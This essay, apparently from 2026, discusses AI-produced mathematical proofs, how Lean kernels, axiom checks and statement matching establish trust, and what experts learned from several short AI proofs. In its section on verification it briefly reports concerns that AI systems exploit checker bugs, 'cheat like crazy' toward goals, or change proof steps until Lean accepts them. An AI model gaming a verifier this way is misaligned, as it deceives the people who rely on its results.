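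The history of another conjecture, André–Oort, suggests what people might miss if they could establish a truth too easily. The conjecture says, roughly, that if many of the "special" points in certain geometric spaces lie in the same region, there must be a geometric reason. By 2010, according to Quanta Magazine's profile of Jacob Tsimerman, a group based in France had proved the conjecture assuming a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis broader than the Dirichlet one. An unreadable proof of that version of the hypothesis in 2010 would have immediately made the conjecture a theorem.

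Jonathan Pila of Oxford was pursuing a different strategy, which at first worked only in the simplest case. Tsimerman combined it with work of his own, and in 2021 he, Pila and Ananth Shankar posted a full proof that did not need the French group's hypothesis. Tsimerman had also taken tools from the problem into another area, Hodge theory, where in 2018 he and two colleagues used them to prove a conjecture that Phillip Griffiths had made in the 1970s. If the hypothesis had been confirmed, people would have had less reason to put another decade into the problem.

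This is a real counterpart to Rav's argument about Goldbach's conjecture, but it is only one case, and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Pila already had his strategy, and mathematicians often look for second proofs of theorems they know to be true. The eleven-year wait for the theorem was also a drawback. Still, the search produced a theorem in a different field, which is a reason not to treat knowing a truth and searching for it as interchangeable.

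### When solving the problem is the goal

Some mathematicians value solved problems apart from understanding, because solving problems is what they care about. Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is "very much a goal-oriented endeavor". He said truth and beauty are there when one zooms out, but "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win".

In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, the philosopher and mathematician Kasirzadeh (2026) describes a related view of the whole field, the checklist model, in which progress consists mainly of proving items on a list of major problems. The alternative, the "generative encounter" model, treats progress as open-ended and, for now, bound up with human purposes, desires and experience. By the checklist model, 2026 was probably the best year in the history of mathematics. But Kasirzadeh describes the list as one that people drew up "at a rather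 recent point in our history". Someone had to decide which problems were major, and someone will have to choose the next ones.

Wanting to solve problems is also different from wanting them solved. When OpenAI finds the Navier–Stokes answer, that satisfies someone who needs it for some purpose, but someone who wanted to find it can no longer be the first to do so, which is the loss Tsimerman warned of in May. So the idea that solving problems is the goal supports AI proofs less than it seems to. An AI solution may be a greater loss for people with that goal than for people who want understanding, because the second group can still study the solution.

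In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) is less sympathetic to the medallists. He compares their declaration to regret that online search stopped people from coming across better books on the library shelf beside the one they wanted. He takes the medallists to mean that the journey is the point, and finds this puzzling for several reasons. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for so long that any benefits of the journey should already have arrived. They did not lament when Grigori Perelman, a recluse, solved another Millennium Prize Problem, and Gans thinks OpenAI and its agent are easier to reach than Perelman. Anyone who values the struggle can also ignore the published answer and work on the problem.

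Tsimerman's experience supports Gans's last point. At 12, he failed a geometry problem in the Canadian Mathematical Olympiad, then spent hours at a University of Toronto blackboard until he solved it. He was "super happy", although other people already had the answer. Solving a problem again works for learning, but a researcher can't publish a result that someone else has already published, and Gans concedes that much of the incentive is gone.

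His other points are weaker. The benefits of working on an old problem can come late, as the last decade of work on André–Oort shows. Perelman may have been a recluse, but specialists could read his papers, and within about four years several teams had written out the argument in full. The medallists care about this process of reading and writing out a proof, which happens after the problem is solved.

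Gans's argument about the prizes is stronger. Mathematicians offered $1 million for each solution, rather than paying people to work on the problems, and never excluded computers. AI companies, which are used to training systems to beat benchmarks, did what the prizes rewarded. If mathematicians wanted understanding, they offered the prizes for something else. This is fair criticism of how they set their targets, though it doesn't show that the targets were what they really valued.

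Nguyen's claim about prestige needs a similar qualification. Finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge with large rewards, and satellite navigation now does it for everyone. Nguyen points out that nobody mourns this, and adds that if machines can solve celebrated problems with enough computing power, that is itself a discovery about the problems. No theorem disappears when its discoverer gets less glory, but many mathematicians value the struggle of their work in a way that sailors never valued working out their position. Kasirzadeh quotes Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student who wrote in July of "a profound spiritual crisis". Hampshire's fear was not about losing prizes but that doing mathematics would become a quaint craft. Satellite navigation also differs from a proof that nobody understands, because its engineers know how it works.

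### How much this side concedes

Nguyen opens his reply by granting the medallists' main premise, and writes that "the true value of mathematics lies in understanding". He later calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". The two remarks are consistent only if he means that people should ultimately want understanding but can do a great deal without it. He also expects that interpreting an AI system's output may take "a village of mathematicians", and thinks this could usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding.

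The people who checked the Riemann proof also wanted an explanation. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses full confidence in the proof and ends by looking forward to work that will help explain its new ideas. In Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Scott Aaronson expects the proof to stand but says that mathematicians "won't be satisfied" with millions of lines of code.

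Daniel Litt's *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) offers the most developed version of this position. It assumes that AI systems will soon surpass people at most or all aspects of mathematics, and argues that human understanding can deepen even as producing interesting mathematics depends on it less. On that view, correct AI proofs are raw material for understanding, and more of them is better. But Litt thinks it plausible that if academic institutions fail to adapt, human understanding will stall by default, and possibly mathematical progress with it. This is a larger concession than Nguyen's, because it suggests that even someone who wants only more theorems has a reason to care whether people understand them.

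So hardly anyone on this side thinks only correctness matters. They disagree with the medallists mainly about whether having a theorem before its explanation does harm. It is hard to see any harm in the case of the primes beyond 10²⁶, since people gained a guarantee and lost nothing they already had. But the harm could be serious in a young field with many approachable questions, like foliations when Thurston worked on them.

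The science writer Elise Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians have been "telescope and astronomer in one", and that AI is separating the two roles. This comparison fits Nguyen's view of mathematical truths as something like natural phenomena. Astronomers were still needed when telescopes improved, and they had more to explain. But they had to check that what they saw was in the sky and not a flaw in the lens, and anyone who builds on an unread proof has to worry about a similar error.

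## How sure can anyone be of a proof that no one has read?

A proof assistant deals with the most obvious worry about an unread proof, which is that one of its steps is wrong. But anyone who relies on the result still trusts that the kernel works, that the proof adds no assumptions, and that the formal statement means what its name suggests. People can check all three without reading the proof, though checking the statement sometimes takes expertise.

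The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or try to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a precaution, since a system rewarded for getting past a checker could learn any trick that works. Tao, quoted in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, says that AI systems given a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. But in *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

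### Kernels and axioms

In July 2026, Lean's kernel and an outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared them to a spare car that you tow everywhere but that won't start when your own car breaks down. Two days later, de Moura gave some evidence in their favor. A researcher at OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. The false disproof had also needed two unrelated bugs, one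 in each program. So a second checker helps, provided people keep it up to date.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four extra kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, along with a formal proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction if the set theory behind the proof is consistent. People checking the Riemann archive in November used this kernel. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, which is somewhat circular, but this would matter only if a bug in the official kernel had let that proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version of con-leche in another programming language. De Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects, one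 of which already has more than 50 million lines.

Even a working kernel will accept whatever follows from a false assumption. Lean lets users declare new axioms and write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The list should contain at most Lean's three standard axioms. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, another is the axiom of choice, and the third makes related objects equal when mathematicians group them together.

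*Small undecidable groups and unrecognizable 4-manifolds* (2026) shows why the command is useful. GPT-5.6 Sol helped to formalise the paper's main theorems, and at one stage the code used five temporary axioms in place of results that nobody had yet formalised. Lean would have accepted the theorems even with those axioms. For the finished version, the command lists only the three standard axioms.

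### A true theorem about the wrong thing

Neither check can show that a theorem is about what its name suggests. A perfect number equals the sum of its proper divisors, the ones smaller than itself. For example, 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether any perfect number is odd, and this Lean code, which uses Mathlib, appears to answer the question:

```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
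  ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n

theorem odd_perfect_exists : ∃ n : ℕ, Odd n ∧ IsPerfect n :=
  ⟨1, odd_one, by simp [IsPerfect]⟩
```

The mistake is in the second line, which uses `divisors` where it should use `properDivisors`. In Mathlib, `divisors` includes the number itself. The only divisor of 1 is 1, so 1 equals the sum of its divisors and counts as "perfect". Although the theorem has nothing to do with perfect numbers, it is true, any sound kernel would accept it, and the list of axioms would look normal.

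Someone could catch this error without looking at the proof by trying the definition on a known case. The number 6 should be perfect, but its divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12. Every number above 1 fails, because 1 and the number itself already add up to more than the number.

On the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard gives an example of the opposite mistake. His version of Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but it doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and no proof of it will compile. An accepted proof is therefore good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, but not against mistakes that make it too easy to prove.

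People have less to read if someone they trust writes the definitions and the statement in a separate file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. *The Herzog–Schönheim Conjecture for Solvable Groups* (2026) comes with such a file, so readers can check only the statement. The formal proof in *Small undecidable groups* is about 28,000 lines long, but the statements take up fewer than 80. However, comparator would still accept the proof if the separate file contained the faulty `IsPerfect`.

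For some famous problems, Mathlib's maintainers have already checked the statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write something complicated and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, so it mattered that Schiller matched the final theorem in the Riemann archive to Mathlib's version. Other problems need definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. Buzzard's example is the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for which one proposed statement relies on more than 10,000 extra lines of code.

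The Lean code may also prove something other than what the accompanying paper claims. According to Buzzard, OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland reports a similar pattern in its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. This evidence comes from one small site checking itself.

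### What a referee catches

Human referees tend to miss different errors than Lean's kernel does. A referee who knew any number theory would notice at once that a paper was counting 1 as a perfect number, but could easily miss a wrong sign deep in a calculation. If the calculation is in Lean, the kernel always rejects the wrong sign, but it can't detect that 1 shouldn't count as perfect.

Referees also don't check proofs line by line the way a kernel does. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article whose proofs strictly followed David Hilbert's formal definition. The referee has to judge whether the gaps could be filled. When Andrew Wiles presented his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, several mathematicians began checking it intensively, but it took two months before a reviewer's question exposed a critical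 gap. Refereeing worked in that case, but few papers get such attention. Andrew Granville told Live Science that he suspects problems even in some well-known and closely examined proofs.

AI proofs written only in prose are harder to judge. Tao points out that bad mathematicians used to write badly and emphasise the wrong things, which warned readers to be careful, but "AI has broken that signal." About 400 of the papers in OpenAI's October release came without Lean code. Three of these have already been retracted because of a sign error. That is a small share, but it includes only papers in which somebody has found an error.

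For these papers, certainty still depends on a person following the argument. Tao wants AI systems to produce formal proofs because, in principle, this "solves most of the problem" of output that is convincing but wrong. Buzzard first took up formalisation because he worried that *human* proofs were incomplete and incorrect. He told Anthropic that checking AI-generated mathematics is usually an extremely laborious process led by people. He would like an AI system to translate its own argument into Lean, read the errors and try again.

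### Errors in the enormous theorem

The classification of finite simple groups gives an idea of how many errors a long human proof can contain. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a finite group. Simple groups are those that can't be broken down into smaller groups, a little like primes, which can't be factored. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

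On 26 October 2026, Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, says that the agents followed the original proof. Most of the errors they exposed were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but in 34 places the formal proof had to depart notably from the published record.

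The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Group theorists study a simple group through its involutions, elements that, like a half-turn, have no net effect when applied twice. For each involution, they look at the smaller group formed by the elements that commute with it, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. The theorem classifies groups in which a certain odd-sized piece of this smaller group does not fit inside the corresponding piece of the whole group. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it another way.

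So experts had used the proof for forty years without removing a false step from a central part of it, and the quasithin case had also been missing until 2004. Yet the classification survived. People understood its strategy, which was sound even where the details weren't. This fits Thurston's view that mathematics is reliable because people think critically about ideas. But this is only one theorem, and Axiom's agents helped make the repairs, so fixing a broken proof may not always require human understanding.

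An unread AI proof in prose has no such protection. If someone finds a false step in it, nobody knows the strategy well enough to guess whether the mistake is a misprint or ruins the argument. A formal proof doesn't need this protection, because it has no false steps as long as the kernel is sound.

People still need to check the statement of the formal classification. It draws on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence against one kind of mistake. If the code defined the Monster group incorrectly, the real Monster would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if the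 definition of one entry were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivially true, as with `IsPerfect`. Only someone who understands the groups can rule that out, although they would have to read 5,600 lines rather than 43 million.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles repaired his proof with his former student Richard Taylor and published it in 1995. In outline, a solution to Fermat's equation would produce an unusual curve called a Frey curve. Wiles's work shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Ken Ribet's theorem then implies that a modular form of a much simpler type would also exist, but there are none of that type. Mathematicians had decades to study and simplify this argument before any computer checked it.

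Claude agents wrote the first complete formal version of the proof between 7 and 17 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents followed a simplified account of Wiles's proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. They usually had other agents check that an intermediate statement was true before working on it, which caught several false ones early. The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

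Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, agreed to look at the code. He ran it in a sandbox, because unknown code can in theory delete files, but his computer ran out of memory. The code compiled after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and that comparator matched its statement to Mathlib's. Buzzard called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement", but The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that it tells us nothing about mathematics, since people already knew that the theorem was true and why.

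The Fermat and Riemann proofs therefore have very similar guarantees. In both, the statement matches Mathlib's, the axioms are the standard three, and more than one checker has accepted the proof. Number theorists can explain only the Fermat proof so far, but this makes no difference to the checks. For a theorem with a short, well-tested statement, people can be about as certain without understanding the proof as with it. They still need to understand the statement, which takes a specialist in the case of the classification.

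Being sure of a theorem also doesn't make anyone sure of an explanation of it. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the formal proof with the papers behind it. The broad strategy matched, but some intermediate results covered only the special cases the proof needed, and others used different definitions. None of these differences established a mathematical error, but they meant that Lean's kernel had checked a variant of the known argument.

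Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that mistranslation can be a serious problem when the prose is new. An AI system that translates a flawed proof into Lean can change the meaning of steps until Lean accepts them, so Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the original proof was right. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, a problem that no program can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show that any particular translation is wrong. But they also give actual mismatches, including one they say is in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

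Such a mismatch doesn't invalidate the theorem if the formal statement is right. But people who read the prose to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that neither a kernel nor a referee has checked.

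## What have people learned from the short proofs found by AI?

Several of the AI proofs of 2026 were only a few pages long, so specialists could read them directly instead of relying on Lean or somebody's summary. These proofs are the best evidence so far of what people can get from an AI proof, because experts could follow them quickly and, in some cases, have since had months to use them.

### Primitive sets

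In April 2026 Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a question that Paul Erdős and two colleagues had asked in 1966. He supplied only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up.

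A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. For example, {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {6, 10, 30} isn't, because 6 and 10 both divide 30. Erdős gave each number n in the set the weight 1/(n log n) and proved in 1935 that the total weight of a primitive set can't exceed a fixed limit. The 1966 conjecture is that if every number in a primitive set is at least x, the set's total weight can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. heise online's *Creative solution* notes that the best earlier bound, which Jared Lichtman published in 2023, was about 40% too high.

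The proof uses a Markov chain, a random process in which each move depends only on the current position. One can picture it as water flowing through the whole numbers, always from a number to one of its multiples. The amounts come from the von Mangoldt function Λ. If q is a power of a prime p, then Λ(q) is log p, and for every other number it is 0. Adding up Λ over all the divisors of n gives log n. For 12, the divisors that count are 2, 4 and 3, and log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. The flow then follows two rules:

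```
water passing through n        = 1 / (n log n)
share of it arriving from n/q  = Λ(q) / log n
```

About 28% of the water at 12 arrives from 6, 28% from 3 and 44% from 4. The shares add up to 100% for every n. Standard estimates for the primes show that each large number passes on almost exactly as much water as it receives, and never more. They also show that the total water crossing from numbers below x to numbers at or above x is about 1.

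Water that has passed through one member of a primitive set can't reach another, because it moves only to multiples and no member is a multiple of another. So the total weight of the members can't exceed the amount of water that crossed x, which is about 1, as conjectured.

Experts had translated the problem into other terms, but GPT worked in the terms in which Erdős and his colleagues had stated it. Terence Tao told Nature that the solution nevertheless implicitly linked whole numbers to probability. He wrote on the forum of Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems website that this link would be a contribution "that goes well beyond the solution of this particular Erdos problem". Daniel Litt, who had not been impressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting".

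On 4 May Tao, Lichtman, Price and five others posted a paper on the proof. Tao's announcement, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), describes the paper as an effort to "digest and document" what had happened. The eight mathematicians also used the method to prove a second conjecture, from 1966, about chains of numbers in which each divides the next, and found a short proof that the primes have the largest total weight of any primitive set. Lichtman had first proved that result a few years earlier with a harder proof. As far as they could tell, everyone had overlooked the method since 1935.

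This is the clearest case of people learning from an AI proof. The paper says only that GPT's output suggested the method, though, and some of the world's best number theorists worked to turn it into one that others could use.

### Unit distances

If we place n points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? With four points, a square gives four such pairs, while a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five.

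A large square grid has many pairs of points at distance 1 if we choose its spacing carefully. When neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. When they are a fifth of a unit apart, it has twelve. Four of these are five steps away along the grid lines, and the other eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other, which is also distance 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². Larger grids allow better spacings, so the number of these pairs per point grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, the number of points. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

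OpenAI announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved this. According to the announcement, mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years that the best solutions looked roughly like square grids (reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*). In the model's arrangements, the number of pairs per point grows like a fixed power of n, which OpenAI called "a polynomial improvement" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). The model kept the idea that makes the grid work, but replaced whole-number coordinates with larger number systems from algebraic number theory, which offer many more ways to take a step of the same length.

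Specialists published remarks to accompany the proof, and one of them thought it showed that AI could have "original ingenious ideas". The proof's ideas were soon useful in the unrelated problem that Alex Kontorovich mentioned in Philadelphia.

A commenter quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* suggested that mathematicians may have missed the counterexample partly because they thought the conjecture was true. If so, they learned about their own judgement as well as about geometry.

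A proof that is short on paper can be very long in Lean, and the length of the code is a poor guide to how much people can learn from a result. The Xena Project post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* compares two AI counterexamples. The one that disproved a conjecture of Erdős's took a million lines, while the one that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's took a thousand. The post's author found the Grothendieck result far more interesting and suggested adding it to Mathlib.

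### The Jacobian conjecture

The rule (x, y) → (x + y², y) moves points of the plane, and the rule (u, v) → (u − v², v) undoes it. Both use only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of a rule, computed from its derivatives, measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks small areas. If it isn't zero at a point, one can undo the rule near that point.

Fortune (2026) traces the Jacobian conjecture to the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. The conjecture says that if a polynomial rule, in any number of variables, has the same nonzero determinant everywhere, then another polynomial rule undoes it everywhere. In general, a rule that can be undone near each point can't always be undone as a whole. For example, the rule (x, y) → (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has determinant e²ˣ, which is never zero, but y and y + 2π give the same output, so the output doesn't determine the input. That rule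 isn't polynomial, and Keller's conjecture amounts to saying that a polynomial rule with a constant nonzero determinant can't send two inputs to the same output. The counterexample shows that it can, a lesson Cook (2026) summarizes in the title *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge found the counterexample with Claude Fable 5 and announced it on 19 July. The counterexample is a list of polynomials that any mathematician can check by hand, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. One way to check it is to compute the determinant, see that it is constant, and then find two different inputs with the same output.

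Mathematicians could follow this almost at once and draw other conclusions from it. For example, they already knew that Jacques Dixmier's conjecture about differential operators implies Keller's, so the general form of Dixmier's conjecture had to be false too.

But checking the polynomials doesn't show how anyone would think of them. Schneier on Security suggests that the AI combined a kind of learned intuition with extensive computer search. Bartosz Naskręcki told The Next Web that such a search takes real insight and that this one took more than a one-line prompt. He and many other mathematicians were waiting for Alpöge's full write-up, which might well be more useful to them than the polynomials. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, thought that one isolated counterexample taught people very little,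 and that finding it was "exactly the kind of thing" to expect of AI.

People can still work backwards from an example to an explanation. In August, Tao tried to do this for a counterexample to a different conjecture, about whether shifted copies of a signal can cancel each other out, but even he could explain it only partially (*A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, 2026).

### Invariant subspaces

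If you stretch the plane by a factor of 2 horizontally and 3 vertically, points on the horizontal axis move but stay on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. In any finite number of dimensions above one, every linear transformation has an invariant subspace like this, provided we allow complex numbers.

The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded transformation of ℓ² has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. ℓ² is an infinite-dimensional space whose points are endless lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. A transformation is bounded if it can't stretch lists by more than a fixed factor, and a subspace is closed if it contains every point that its members approach. For example, the transformation that turns (a, b, c, ...) into (0, a, b, c, ...) keeps no line in place, but the lists that begin with 0 form an invariant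 subspace, because the transformation turns each of them into another list that begins with 0.

Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes earlier attempts to prove that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is yes. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof at a congress in January 2013, but a gap was found within days and they withdrew it. They later published the work without that claim, and it still gave other mathematicians a new approach to the problem. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had found a counterexample in a more general kind of space, posted a paper arguing that there is no counterexample in ℓ².

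The five-page paper that Anthropic posted on 2 December, signed by Claude, proves that the answer is no. The construction starts with a transformation of a finite-dimensional space that sends every point to zero when repeated enough times. For example, applying (a, b, c) → (0, a, b) three times always gives (0, 0, 0). Claude then extended such transformations to larger and larger spaces, keeping the changes small enough that the sequence converges to a single transformation T of ℓ². Every finite stage has invariant subspaces, so the difficulty is ensuring that none survives in the limit. The proof assumes that one does and derives a contradiction.

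The crucial step is joining the finite blocks. In October OpenAI had published a similar construction for an easier problem, in which T could have invariant subspaces as long as they weren't hyperinvariant. A hyperinvariant subspace is one that every transformation commuting with T maps into itself. OpenAI's construction separated the blocks with projections that commute with T. A projection flattens the space onto one part of it, and if the projection commutes with T, then T maps that part into itself. So the projections produce invariant subspaces, which Claude had to avoid. Claude instead linked copies of the same block by small perturbations.

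Claude read OpenAI's construction on 5 November and had a proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the writing. The paper and its Lean version differ in small ways, such as a factor of two in one estimate, but the paper has only five pages of prose, so experts could check its own argument.

The mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step walkthrough by 6 December, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), which also reran the Lean proof through three kernels. So within four days a specialist understood the construction well enough to explain it. It is too early to know whether the linked blocks will be useful for anything else.

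### Gowers's test

All of these four results except the one on primitive sets are counterexamples. Gowers (2026) noticed the same pattern in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* on 12 August. OpenAI had just announced solutions to ten major problems, which Gowers called "extraordinarily impressive". One was in Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that become unavoidable in large enough collections. For instance, any group of six people must include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. OpenAI showed that if there are k possible relationships instead of two, the number of people needed to guarantee three who all have the same relationship with each other grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

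The most famous AI results were nearly all counterexamples, or at least examples of something new. Gowers doubted that AI has a special talent for statements of the form "there exists". Ivan Vinogradov's theorem also has this form, since it means that there exists a number beyond which every odd number is a sum of three primes, but nobody would call it a counterexample.

Gowers thought the better explanation was that language models can draw on a huge amount of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts. Some ways of finding an example suit them well, such as trying standard objects in turn or choosing an object at random. Other ways, such as trying to prove the opposite and seeing where the proof breaks down, depend on judging whether an unfinished approach is getting anywhere, which Gowers called having a "nose". He thought people might still have an advantage here, partly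 because published proofs leave out the dead ends that a model could have learned from.

His evidence was mostly anecdotal. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often reduced his question to a narrower one, and could do so five times without obvious progress. Experts reading AI solutions were often amazed at first, then decided that a specialist could have found the approach with a small hint. But people say this about human proofs too, since most ideas look easier once someone has had them. The companion remarks on unit distances also gave more credit for originality.

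Gowers expected AI to improve quickly here, and said that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that it had a nose. The problem generalises a question about the card game Set, which is how many of its 81 cards you can lay out without three of them forming a "set". The answer for the real game is 20, and mathematicians wanted to know how it grows as the cards gain more features. The 2016 proof greatly improved on the previous best bounds, using a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying. Other mathematicians then rushed to find other uses for the method.

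### Has anything passed?

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published two days before Gowers's post, describes a candidate that he didn't discuss. Claude, asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, instead raised the proven minimum proportion of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. This was a theorem rather than a counterexample, and it impressed mathematicians, according to Scientific American. But the proof drew heavily on earlier work, so it is not a clear case of a wholly unexpected method.

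The invariant subspace proof doesn't pass the test either. It builds an object in stages, each dealing with one more requirement, and this method is on Gowers's list of standard ones. Claude also adapted a construction that was only weeks old. That construction came from an AI system too, so the two results together may deserve more credit than either alone.

Before Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the famous AI results had been counterexamples. The proof might pass Gowers's test of providing a method that comes to seem beautiful and natural with hindsight, but mathematicians can't judge that until somebody has worked out what the method is.

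The best match may be the primitive sets proof, which came four months before the test. Its method was new to the experts, seems natural in hindsight, and quickly led to other theorems. But it's a much smaller result than the cap-set bound, and Gowers didn't name it. He also warned that an idea that looks original might be hidden in a model's training data. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts that people will argue about this when somebody says an AI system has passed the test.

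### Which results teach least

Counterexamples can teach mathematicians useful methods. Gowers gives the example of a 1981 result by Efim Gluskin, who showed that two spaces of the same dimension can have about as little in common as the known limits allow. Gluskin did this by choosing the spaces at random, an idea that Gowers calls "beautiful and highly influential". The unit distance result is also a counterexample, and people were soon using its ideas. Readers of both results could see how the object was built and adapt the method to build others, whereas readers of the Jacobian counterexample could see only the polynomials themselves.

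People also learn from failing to solve a problem. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are all 6. He discovered that the same process leads to a constant for all nth powers, which helped him understand polynomials when he met them later at school. Mathematicians spent 87 years making such attempts on the Jacobian conjecture, and a list of polynomials can't replace them. But mathematicians keep what they learned, and those who believed the conjecture now know that they were trying to prove something false.

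People probably learn least from results released in large numbers with little explanation. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She accuses OpenAI of neglecting this duty in its October release, which spread 372 results over some 700 PDFs without properly crediting earlier ideas. A reader who wants to learn from one of these papers first has to work out what is new in it.

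The four short proofs are also unusually favourable cases, because each settled a question that specialists already cared about. The primitive sets paper had eight authors, including the person who knew the problem best. If every result in the October release needed a team of eight, mathematicians would have to fill nearly 3,000 places on those teams.

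## How far are the Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis proofs understood?

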